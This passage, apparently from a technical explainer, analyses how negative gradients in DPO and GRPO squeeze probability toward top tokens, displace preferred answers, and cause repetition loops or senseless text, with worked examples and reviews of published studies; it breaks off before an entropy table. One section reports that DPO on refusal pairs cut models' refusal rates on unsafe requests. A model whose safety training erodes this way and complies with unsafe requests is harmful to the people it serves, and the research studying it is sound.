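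Repeated steps against "moon" raise a different issue, which is how to measure the damage. Dividing the formula for Δp(i) by p(i) gives the change in a bystander's log-probability:

Δ log p(i) = η · w · ( p(i) + p(y) − C )

When one token already has nearly all the probability, C is close to 1, and the bracket is close to −C for any unlikely bystander. The bystander's log-probability then falls by about ηwC per step, however small its probability already is. The penalised token's log-probability falls by ηw(1 + C), only about twice as fast.

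In the five-word example, the probability of "mat" rises from 0.992 to 0.99994 between the fifth and tenth steps against "moon", a gain of less than 0.01. Over the same five steps, the probability of "sofa" falls from 0.006 to 0.00004, a factor of about 144. Samples from the model would be "mat" nearly every time both before and after, but "sofa" has gone from rare to practically impossible. To restore it, later training would have to undo the whole change in the logits.

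This affects how to read measurements on whole answers, which researchers normally report as log-probabilities. An answer of a hundred words might have a log-probability of −150, or a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. If that falls to −200, the answer becomes vastly less likely in relative terms, but the probability lost is far too small to produce a visible rise anywhere else. Ren and Sutherland ask where the probability went, since every answer they tracked became less likely. Part of the explanation is that those answers had very little probability to lose. The squeeze on probability itself occurs at individual positions, where the next word still has real competitors.

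### What Ren and Sutherland proved

Ren and Sutherland analyse a simple classifier in which a fixed function turns the input x into a feature vector φ(x), and a layer of trainable weights turns φ(x) into one logit for each class. A gradient step on those weights changes the logits by exactly the amounts used above, except that the learning rate is multiplied by the squared norm of φ(x). Their calculation therefore covers steps of any size, and its central formula gives the ratio of each class's new probability to its old one.

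That ratio can be written as

new p(i) / old p(i) = exp(Δz(i)) / [sum of p(j) · exp(Δz(j)) over all classes j]

The denominator is the same for every class, so the class whose logit rises most has the largest ratio and the one whose logit falls has the smallest. Because the new probabilities sum to 1, the average of the ratios, weighted by the old probabilities, is also 1. The largest ratio must therefore be above 1 and the smallest below 1. Only the penalised class's logit falls, so its probability must fall. Its strongest rival, the most likely of the remaining classes, has the logit that rises most, so the rival's probability must rise. Ren and Sutherland present these two results as guarantees for any starting distribution, and describe most of their other claims as trends.

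| Claim about a penalty on class y | Status in Ren and Sutherland | Result from the first-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| The penalised class becomes less likely | Guarantee | Holds |
| Its strongest rival becomes more likely | Guarantee | Holds |
| If all V classes start equally likely, the others gain equally | Proved for this special case | Each gains ηw/V² |
| Likely classes tend to rise and unlikely ones to fall | Trend | The dividing line is C − p(y) |
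| A peakier distribution squeezes more | Trend | Holds if y is a valley; fails if y is the main peak |
| A less likely target squeezes more | Trend | Holds for the losses of bystanders, but not for the gain of the strongest rival |
| Larger learning rates and larger features amplify everything | Trend | Both scale the step |

Part of the "rich get richer" claim always holds. Among the bystanders, a class that was more likely before the step has a higher ratio of new to old probability, because its logit rises more. The number of ratios above 1 varies from case to case.

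When a distribution is peaky, meaning that a few classes hold most of the probability, penalising one class lowers all the others except the strongest rival, provided the dominant class is not the one penalised. The derivation in Ren and Sutherland's appendix assumes this condition. The five-word distribution is peaky but does not meet the condition, because "mat" is the dominant word, and penalising it raised every other word.

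For unlikely targets, they claim both that the other classes fall further and that the strongest rival rises more. With the same starting distribution and the same weight, the formula supports the first claim but not the second. Each bystander's change contains the term p(y), so a smaller p(y) makes every bystander do worse, including the strongest rival, which gains less. One step against "sofa", at 0.20, raises "mat" by 0.178, compared with 0.104 for the step against "moon". The share of that gain supplied by the other bystanders does grow, from 19% in the step against "sofa" to 92% in the step against "moon".

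Ren offers an intuition for why the most likely competing class gains probability. A penalty can reduce a class's probability by lowering the numerator of the softmax or by raising its denominator. When the numerator is already tiny, that leaves raising the denominator. The exponential function grows fastest where it is already large, so a small rise in the top logit increases the denominator more than the same rise in any other logit. Gradient descent makes the largest changes where they have the most effect, so it raises the top logit most.

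### The toy experiments

To illustrate the effect, Ren and Sutherland built a classifier with 50 classes and five features, gave it random weights, and applied single steps with a learning rate of 0.5 in size. They compared penalties in three situations:

- With a flat starting distribution, in which each class had a probability of about 0.02, they penalised class 42. It fell sharply, and its probability spread evenly over all the others.
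- With a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and the rest were not, they penalised class 11, the most likely one. Its probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed.
- With the same uneven distribution, they penalised class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001. Class 11 rose steeply and everything else fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10.

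The last two cases give the clearest evidence in the experiment because they differ only in the target. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained probability after penalising class 11, a peak, and lost it after penalising class 42, a valley. The formula explains both results. Penalising class 11 brings the threshold C − p(y) to zero or below. Penalising class 42 leaves the threshold at almost exactly C, and the probabilities of the three runners-up were all below that.

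Ren and Sutherland repeated the valley case with 1,000 classes and found a more extreme squeeze, with some probabilities falling by many orders of magnitude. They infer that the effect would matter in language models even at small learning rates, since a typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. The formula gives little support to that inference, because adding thousands of tokens with almost no probability barely changes C or the effect on the existing tokens. They also suggest that the squeeze may have been stronger because larger features made the step larger. A large vocabulary does make it easier to find a valley to penalise, but the concentration of the distribution and the size of the step determine how strong the squeeze is.

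Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reran these cases with 50 and 1,000 classes and reported the same behaviour. They also tested a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the step when the target's probability is below a chosen level. For the valley case without the gate, they describe "extreme squeezing" but also say the update "effectively freezes", with a maximum change of about three in a million.

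The two descriptions are consistent only if one distinguishes probability from log-probability. A change of three in a million means that hardly any probability moved, as happens when one class already has nearly all of it. The log-probabilities of the other classes can still drop substantially in the same step. Mouiche and Bahi add that the gate, with a value of about 0.38, keeps the update effective. But multiplying a step by 0.38 can only make the top class gain less, so the gate must help by reducing the drop in the other classes, not by restarting a stalled update.

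Their choice of threshold also limits what the test can show. Under their formula, the gate equals 0.38 only when the target's probability is about 1% below the threshold. A target far down in a valley would have shut the gate almost completely. The experiment confirms that a softmax and a negative gradient are enough to cause squeezing, but it gives weaker evidence about how the gate behaves across a range of cases.

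### Accounts that stop at the logits

Several later papers explain squeezing with a shorter argument that follows the logits and omits the normalisation. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider reinforcement learning that lowers the probability of an incorrect token. They calculate that each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, and conclude that the dominant token gets a large boost while valid but unlikely alternatives get almost none. They argue that negative feedback therefore drives the model towards irreversible collapse. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality and notes that the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

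The logits are calculated correctly, but the conclusion does not follow, because a rise in a token's logit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in its probability. Penalizing "moon" raises the logit of "sofa" by 0.20 but lowers the probability of "sofa" by 30%. Penalizing "mat" raises the logit of "moon" by only 0.01, but the probability of "moon" rises by 16% because the sum of exponentiated logits in the softmax denominator shrinks.

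The second case matters more to Wang and colleagues because they are writing about models that train on their own samples, where most penalised tokens are peaks. They argue that once a valid path has become unlikely, later penalties on the dominant path fail to bring it back. However, a single step against a peak raises the probability of every alternative at least a little, including the unlikely ones. The strongest alternative recovers fastest, so their concern about diversity has some basis. Unlikely alternatives can lose probability when the penalised token is a valley, or when repeated penalties have turned it into one.

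Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attempt a derivation that includes the normalisation, but they let the penalty lower only the target's own logit and hold the others fixed. If the target m has probability p(m) and its logit changes by a negative amount δ, every other token's probability becomes

p′(j) = p(j) / ( 1 + p(m) · (e^δ − 1) )

Since δ is negative, e^δ − 1 is negative and the denominator is less than 1, so every other token gains probability. Huo and colleagues make a sign error and conclude that every other token loses probability. They also claim that the top token loses the least in relative terms and so gains relative to the others, but in their own formula the probabilities of all non-target tokens change by the same factor.

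Once corrected, Huo and colleagues' argument shows that the squeezing effect depends on how the update changes the logits of the other words. Lowering only the logit of "moon", by 0.99, would raise the probability of each other word by 0.6%, taking "mat" to 0.704 and "sofa" to 0.201, so there would be no squeezing. A real gradient step also raises each other word's logit in proportion to its probability, and this causes the harm. Elsewhere in the paper, Huo and colleagues correctly attribute the fall in nearly all tokens' probabilities to a larger normalisation constant, but in their derivation the constant gets smaller. They repeat this error for whole sequences, so that proof does not establish squeezing either.

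### The limits of a one-step analysis

The threshold C − p(y) is exact only for very small steps. At η = 1, the first-order formula would lower "moon" from 0.01 to −0.005, which is impossible for a probability. Large steps can also move tokens near the threshold in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the example's third step against "mat", "mat" was still a peak at 0.443, above C at 0.378, so every other word should have gained. Instead, "roof" and "moon" fell slightly, because the squeeze toward "sofa" began before the step ended. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), which derives the same kind of formula for training one model on another's judgements, adds that when the first-order change is zero, the higher-order terms can still move a token either way. The two guarantees, however, hold for a step of any size.

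Ren and Sutherland also hold the features fixed and train only the last layer, on a single input. In a language model, the penalty also changes the lower layers, and therefore the features. This changes the logits further, and tends to push down tokens whose output weights resemble those of the penalised token. A penalty on "moon" could then lower "moons" and "lunar" by more than the formula allows. If the most likely other token also has similar output weights, it could lose its guaranteed gain.

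Finally, the analysis contains no positive example, whereas methods such as DPO always supply one. If a preferred and a rejected token compete at the same position with equal weight, the two updates are η(e_y⁺ − p) and −η(e_y⁻ − p), and the terms in p cancel. The preferred token's logit rises by η, the rejected one's falls by η, and no other logit changes. With η = 1, preferring "sofa" to "moon" would raise the probability of "sofa" from 0.20 to 0.41 and lower that of "mat" from 0.70 to 0.52, instead of shifting probability from the other tokens to "mat". Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but point out that it requires identical contexts. Two answers to the same question share a context only up to the first word on which they differ.

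## Why the preferred answer can become less likely too

DPO trains a model to favor one answer over another, yet the favored answer often becomes less likely too. The squeezing effect in a single prediction cannot explain this alone, because the two updates have opposite effects on other words and cancel wherever the answers share a context. Once the answers diverge, the updates affect each other only through the weights that the network uses for all its predictions.

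### How a step on one text changes another

Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a small gradient step as a product of three factors. Let u be the context on which the step trains the model and o any context whose prediction we want to follow. The log-probabilities at o change by approximately

Δ log p_o = −η · A_o · K(o, u) · G_u

The factors act from right to left:

- G_u is the push from the loss, with one slope for each logit at u. For ordinary training on a token y it is p − e_y, and for the log p penalty it is e_y − p.
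- K(o, u) measures how similar the two contexts look to the network. Each logit has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, and each entry of K is the inner product of one such gradient at o and one at u. An entry is large when both logits depend strongly on the same weights. The technical name for K is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- A_o depends only on the current prediction at o. It turns logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their probability-weighted average, as in the softmax formula for a single prediction.

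In his thesis, Ren calls these factors the prediction gap, similarity and normalization.

Ren and Sutherland trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 made it more likely to give the label 4 to other 4s, and to images of other digits that resembled a 4. Over a whole training run, the digits that influenced each other most were pairs such as 4 and 9, or 5 and 3.

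The same thing happens between sentences. If only the last layer trains, K reduces to a single number, the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors. Suppose it is 1 for "The cat sat on the" with itself and 0.5 for that sentence with "The dog slept on the". A log p penalty on "moon" after the cat sentence, with η = 1, then moves the logits after the dog sentence half as far:

| Word | Probability after the dog sentence | Logit change | New probability |
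|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.20 | +0.35 | 0.248 |
| sofa | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.579 |
| floor | 0.15 | +0.035 | 0.136 |
| roof | 0.03 | +0.01 | 0.026 |
| moon | 0.02 | −0.495 | 0.011 |

"Sofa" was the most likely word after the dog sentence, but it lost probability. "Mat" gained probability because it was the most likely word after the cat sentence, where the penalty was applied. The penalty therefore shifts probability in other contexts toward that word, which may be wrong there.

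An answer of 100 tokens is 100 predictions, each with its own context made up of the prompt and the answer's earlier words. A training step on that answer changes each prediction in another answer by the sum of 100 contributions, one from each prediction in the trained answer. Ren and Sutherland extend the analysis to a whole run by assuming that the relative sizes of these similarities stay fairly stable. They confirmed this directly for the digit network. For language models, K takes too much compute to calculate, so they estimated a lower bound on K from the observed changes in probability, and that bound was also fairly stable.

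### Two opposing pushes

DPO applies an upward push at the preferred answer's contexts and a downward push at the rejected answer's, both with the same weight w. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log p(y⁺) and log p(y⁻) with respect to all the network's weights. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by ηw(g⁺ − g⁻), so

Δ log p(y⁺) = η · w · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

Δ log p(y⁻) = η · w · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

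The gap between the two answers grows by ηw‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. But the preferred answer still becomes less likely whenever g⁺·g⁻ is greater than ‖g⁺‖².

This can happen only if g⁻ is larger than g⁺, however similar their directions, because otherwise g⁺·g⁻ cannot exceed ‖g⁺‖². If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, g⁻ must be more than twice as large. Unlikely tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones, and a long answer sums more of them. The risk is therefore greatest when the rejected answer is long or improbable and the model already predicts the preferred answer well.

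### What happened to other answers during DPO

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two collections of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the average log-probability of many kinds of reply, including the two original answers, paraphrases written by ChatGPT, good answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and scrambled words.

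Ren and Sutherland first looked at ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers. Replies that resembled those answers became more likely at first and less likely later, while scrambled words became less likely throughout. Preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even as responses to prompts they did not fit. They suggest that this is one source of hallucination, since a model may answer one question with material it learned for another.

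Under DPO, nearly all the tracked text became less likely. Across models, the likelihood of the preferred answer typically rose a little and then fell, but it always fell more slowly than that of the rejected answer. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell faster than the answer itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected answer. The training data contained no paraphrases of either. This order fits the decomposition, in which an update that raises or lowers the likelihood of one answer does the same to similar text, but less strongly.

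The general decline is harder to explain that way, since a weakened push against one rejected answer should have little effect on an unrelated sentence. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline to squeezing, and checked whether the missing probability had moved to the model's top-ranked tokens. At each position in a preferred answer, they gave the model the answer's preceding words and recorded the log-probability of the top-ranked token. The sum over the answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For a 100-token answer, that would raise the typical top token's probability from about 0.32 to 0.53. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

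The model did not generate these top tokens as a continuous answer, and they may not form one. Both totals include the same value at positions where the preferred answer's own token ranks first. The widening gap between the rising top-token total and the falling preferred-answer total must therefore come from positions where another token ranks first. At those positions, the model was assigning more probability to a token other than the preferred answer's.

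Supervised training before DPO made the decline faster. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten passes of supervised training, with the same learning rate in both stages, and probabilities fell fastest after ten. They explain that longer training makes the predictions more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, which strengthens the squeeze. The gradient formula suggests a second reason. A model already trained on the preferred answers has little left to learn from them, so g⁺ is small and pushes their probability up only weakly.

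### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To simplify the problem, the experiment ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt with one-token answers, and repeated this with ten prompts. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, the model had one pass of supervised training on the preferred words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the runs, for some of the word pairs.

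| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because probability moved from "Yes" to variants of the same word. In the other rows, much of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Similar results appeared in models without the supervised stage, so that stage can worsen displacement but isn't required for it.

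Both words compete in the same context here, so the squeezing terms cancel and the cause must lie elsewhere. Razin and colleagues trace it to the step before the logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the context's feature vector, here called the hidden vector h, and the token's own output vector W. Training changes both. A DPO step moves the hidden vector toward W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' output vectors. To first order, the logit of any token k then changes by

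Δz(k) = η · w · ( W(k)·[W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)] + s(k) · ‖h‖² )

where s(k) is +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. The first term comes from moving the hidden vector and the second from moving the output vectors.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the preferred word can become less likely. Suppose the first number places a word on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "Never" further toward the negative end than "No". Let h be (0.9, 0.8) and ηw be 0.1.

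| Word | Output vector | Before | Only output vectors train | Hidden vector trains too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 10) | 0.876 | 0.897 | 0.715 |
| Never | (−6, 10) | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.271 |

"No" and "Never" differ only in how negative they are. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (3, 0), which points toward the affirmative end. Moving the hidden vector in that direction therefore makes "Yes" more likely and both "No" and "Never" less likely. The loss still improves because "Never" falls further than "No". If the hidden vector stays fixed, "No" gains probability as intended.

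Razin and colleagues often found that the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected words had a large component unrelated to the preferred word. Output vectors tend to encode meaning as directions, which explains how training a model to prefer one near-synonym over another can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely. The researchers' formulas describe the direction of change at one moment and assume that hidden vectors can be adjusted freely, although a network with shared weights produces them.

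### Longer answers and the CHES score

For longer answers, each position in the preferred answer also interacts with each position in the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer has token a where the model's distribution is p, and the rejected answer has token b where the distribution is q. Through the shared output vectors, the penalty on b changes the log-probability of a by −ηw · (h⁺·h⁻) · α, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden vectors at the two positions. Razin and colleagues define α as the inner product of the two prediction errors, e_a − p and e_b − q. Multiplying it out gives

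α = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + [sum of p(j) · q(j) over all tokens j]

A positive α lowers the probability of the preferred answer when the hidden vectors are similar. If the contexts are identical and the tokens differ, −α equals p(a) + p(b) − C, which is the squeezing formula for a single prediction. The last term of α is therefore the squeezing effect of one context on another, and it is large when the model gives high probability to the same tokens in both contexts.

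The first term adds the harm from penalising a token that both answers use. This harm is greatest when the model does not yet give the shared token a high probability. If the token's probability is 0.1 in both contexts and the sum is 0.3, α is 1.1. If its probability is 0.9 in both, α is only about 0.01, because the token is already so likely that one step changes little.

Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and replaced them all with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

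CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to become less likely, g⁺·g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖², with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger drop in its likelihood. Computing the score requires only one run of the model over the data and no training.

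To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They then trained on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores had worse displacement for every model. Preferred answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets and lost a great deal in the highest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only the final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

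The score also reflects answer length. Rejected answers were often longer than preferred ones in high-scoring pairs, and shorter in low-scoring pairs. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in a rejected answer usually raises the score. Neither of the measures it was compared with captures the difference in length, so length may account for part of the score's advantage.

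### When training on refusals produces compliance

Displacement had serious consequences when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

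| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they dropped similarly on held-out prompts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, as with "No" over "Never" but longer. As the models learned to favour one refusal over another, probability moved from refusals to compliance.

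Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusals. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again beyond that. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

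Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are universal, and developers have used DPO successfully on many models. But the experiment shows that sampling answers from the model itself is not enough to prevent them. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, so they were not the improbable, off-policy text that Ren and Sutherland regard as most dangerous.

### Squeezing and similarity compared

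Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing fully explains displacement. Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing for one-token answers and fixed features. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting a preference loss never lowers the preferred token's probability, because the two pushes on other tokens cancel.

The objection is correct for that setting, but it does not rule out squeezing in long answers. Ren and Sutherland say that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. That statement needs a limit, because if the contexts had nothing in common, K would be zero and the preferred answer would simply gain. The formulas distinguish four cases:

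| Contexts of the competing tokens | Effect on the preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Identical, with fixed hidden vector | It gains, and squeezing cancels |
| Identical, with trainable hidden vector | It can lose if the two tokens have similar output vectors |
| Different, with similar hidden vectors | It can lose through squeezing and shared words |
| Different, with unrelated hidden vectors | It gains, while squeezing affects the rejected answer's contexts |

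Real answers to the same question mostly fall into the third case, where the two explanations overlap. The similarity between the answers determines how strongly the penalty affects the preferred answer, and squeezing is part of that effect.

This overlap makes many experiments hard to interpret. A long rejected answer raises the CHES score, but it also contains more tokens to penalise, which creates more opportunities for squeezing. Ren and Sutherland found that later declines were slower when they first trained a model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, and they count this as evidence for squeezing. But the extra training would also shorten g⁻, which would weaken the push that reaches the preferred answer.

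Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the three-factor analysis to models that read images as well as text. They attribute DPO's instability to squeezing and shrink the penalty on rejected answers that are already unlikely. Their full two-stage method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for DPO. A smaller penalty should help under either explanation, so the improvement does not favour one over the other.

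Two results are more informative. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, unrelated sentences became less likely. This suggests squeezing, because similarity between the preferred and rejected answers explains little about other text. Squeezing cancels out in the one-token experiments, so those results suggest that movement of the hidden vector is the cause there.

### Correct answers in reinforcement learning

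GRPO also trains a model to make some answers to a question more likely and others less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of displacement in GRPO, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training raises a correct answer's log-probability by less than a small constant ε, or lowers it.

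One experiment tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and only questions with both right and wrong answers were kept. For each of these questions, the model was given a single GRPO update, the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers was measured, and the model was reset. The log-probability rose only slightly for many questions, and in one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models it fell for a substantial share of them.

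They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero, so that only correct answers contributed. The gains were generally much larger, and were several times larger for many of the questions that had gained least. In the mathematics-trained Qwen model, however, some correct answers gained less without the penalties. Deng and colleagues suggest that squeezing may sometimes help by moving probability to a correct answer that the model already favours.

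The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. Some had a mistake near the end, and others had the correct result in the wrong format. In one example, the task was to count the odd primes below 30, of which there are nine. The wrong answer listed the primes and the odd numbers, then omitted 29 from the overlap and counted eight. GRPO penalised the whole answer equally, including the correct steps.

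Deng and colleagues scored each token in a wrong answer to find the harmful ones, summing α · (h⁺·h⁻) over all tokens in the correct answers. High scores often fell on words from valid steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example. This fits the formula for α, in which uncertain words that both answers share do the most harm. Removing the penalty from the high-scoring tokens made the likelihood of correct answers rise more on every question, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. In full training runs, reducing the penalty on high-scoring tokens raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over GRPO, across five combinations of model and training data.

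Removing every penalty eliminated the main cause of displacement and led to a larger gain for known correct answers, but it did not produce a better model overall. The mathematics-trained Qwen model averaged 39.84% on five benchmarks when it trained on correct answers only, compared with 41.14% with penalties. The difference is small, and about half of it comes from one problem on a 30-problem test.

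## How suppression turns into repeated or senseless text

A model generates text by choosing one token from its predicted distribution, adding it to the context and predicting again, so a distorted distribution affects all later predictions. The text tends to loop if training has concentrated probability on too few tokens, and drifts into unrelated words if training has spread probability too widely. YSS and colleagues show examples of both from reinforcement learning runs that went wrong, in which some models generated repetitive, malformed text and others generated varied text unrelated to the task.

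### How a loop sustains itself

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported a rate of 0.02% in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on those articles and had it always choose the most likely next token. After a passage about a lunar crater, the model kept repeating one sentence about the crater's location.

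To find the cause, they took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each up to 100 times in the context, and measured the probability of each token at every repetition. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. Random strings showed this effect too, but the average rose faster and reached a higher ceiling for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

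Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement, because each copy makes the next one more likely. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same pattern in models of up to 30 billion parameters and reported that one repeated token is enough to start it. The pattern also occurs in speech models. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

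Researchers disagree about why models tend to repeat text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations that experiments have not yet decided between. The tendency may come from repetitive training text, or from copying circuits, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Under either explanation, the tendency exists before anyone applies a penalty, so a negative gradient only has to trigger it.

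### From a sharp distribution to a loop

How long a loop lasts depends on the model's chance of leaving it. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase and always gives the phrase's next token a probability of q. It completes another copy with probability Q = q¹⁰, and the expected number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q). This is about 0.5 copies for q = 0.9, 9 for q = 0.99 and 99 for q = 0.999. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 moves less than 1% of the probability at each position but makes the loop about ten times longer. Squeezing produces this kind of change because it moves probability to the top token from the alternatives that could end the loop.

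Common settings for generating text can remove those alternatives completely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and discards the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, "mat" and "sofa" both remain in the five-word example. Three steps of the log p penalty against "moon", with η = 1, raise the probability of "mat" to 0.95, which leaves it as the only candidate even though the penalty never targeted "sofa".

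In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how often repetition alone has this result. They repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the odds that a typical token would continue the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 66 million to 1 in another. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the models could not have left the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Sampling from the full distribution always makes leaving possible, but a loop can still last until the program reaches its length limit.

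Changing the sampling temperature tests more directly whether sharper distributions cause loops. Sampling at a low temperature divides all the logits by a number below 1, which sharpens the predictions without any training. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems. All the models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

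Looping also has causes other than sharpness. When set to always choose the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers and QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model has not learned to distinguish the right step from nine others, it splits the 70% evenly among the ten, giving each 7%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then its most likely choice, so the model keeps repeating it.

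Some loops begin when a model is uncertain. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models fall back on repetition when they are unsure of the next token. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that repeated statements in reasoning often follow clusters of high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait". A repetitive output therefore doesn't prove that training has sharpened a model's predictions. These experiments also don't test whether negative gradients cause loops, because they study repetition without applying a negative gradient.

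### How a flat distribution produces random words

At any position in a text, most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense. Suppose a model gives the senseless tokens a combined probability of 0.01%. A 200-token answer then has a 2% chance of containing at least one of them. If training raises their combined probability to 1%, the chance is 87%, and at 5% the average answer contains ten. Each senseless token also becomes part of the context, which makes sensible continuations harder to predict.

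Always choosing the most likely token can hide this kind of damage, because the output may look normal while the rest of the distribution deteriorates. But it also makes loops more likely, so the same model can produce normal text under one sampling method and repeated or senseless text under another.

### Which penalties raise entropy

Entropy distinguishes the two kinds of distortion, and a short formula gives the effect of a single penalty on it. To first order, small changes in the probabilities change the entropy H by

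ΔH = −[sum of Δp(i) · log p(i) over all tokens i]

Entropy therefore rises when probability moves from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Inserting the changes caused by a penalty of weight w on token y gives the rule that YSS and colleagues derive:

ΔH = η · w · ( p(y) log p(y) + M + H · (p(y) − C) )

Here C is the sum of squared token probabilities, which separates peaks from valleys, and M is minus the sum of p(j)² log p(j) over all tokens j.

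To first order, penalising a valley token never raises entropy. To prove this, YSS and colleagues hold the distribution fixed and treat the bracket as a function of p(y) alone. The function is convex, so between any two points its graph lies on or below the straight line joining them. It is zero or negative at both ends of the valley range, p(y) = 0 and p(y) = C, so it cannot be positive in between.

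Penalising the most likely token never lowers entropy to first order. Penalising any other peak usually raises entropy, but not always. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, C (the sum of their squares) is 0.391. The second token is a peak because its probability is above C, yet penalising it slightly lowers entropy.

For the five words that could follow "The cat sat on the", the rule gives these changes in entropy, in units of η:

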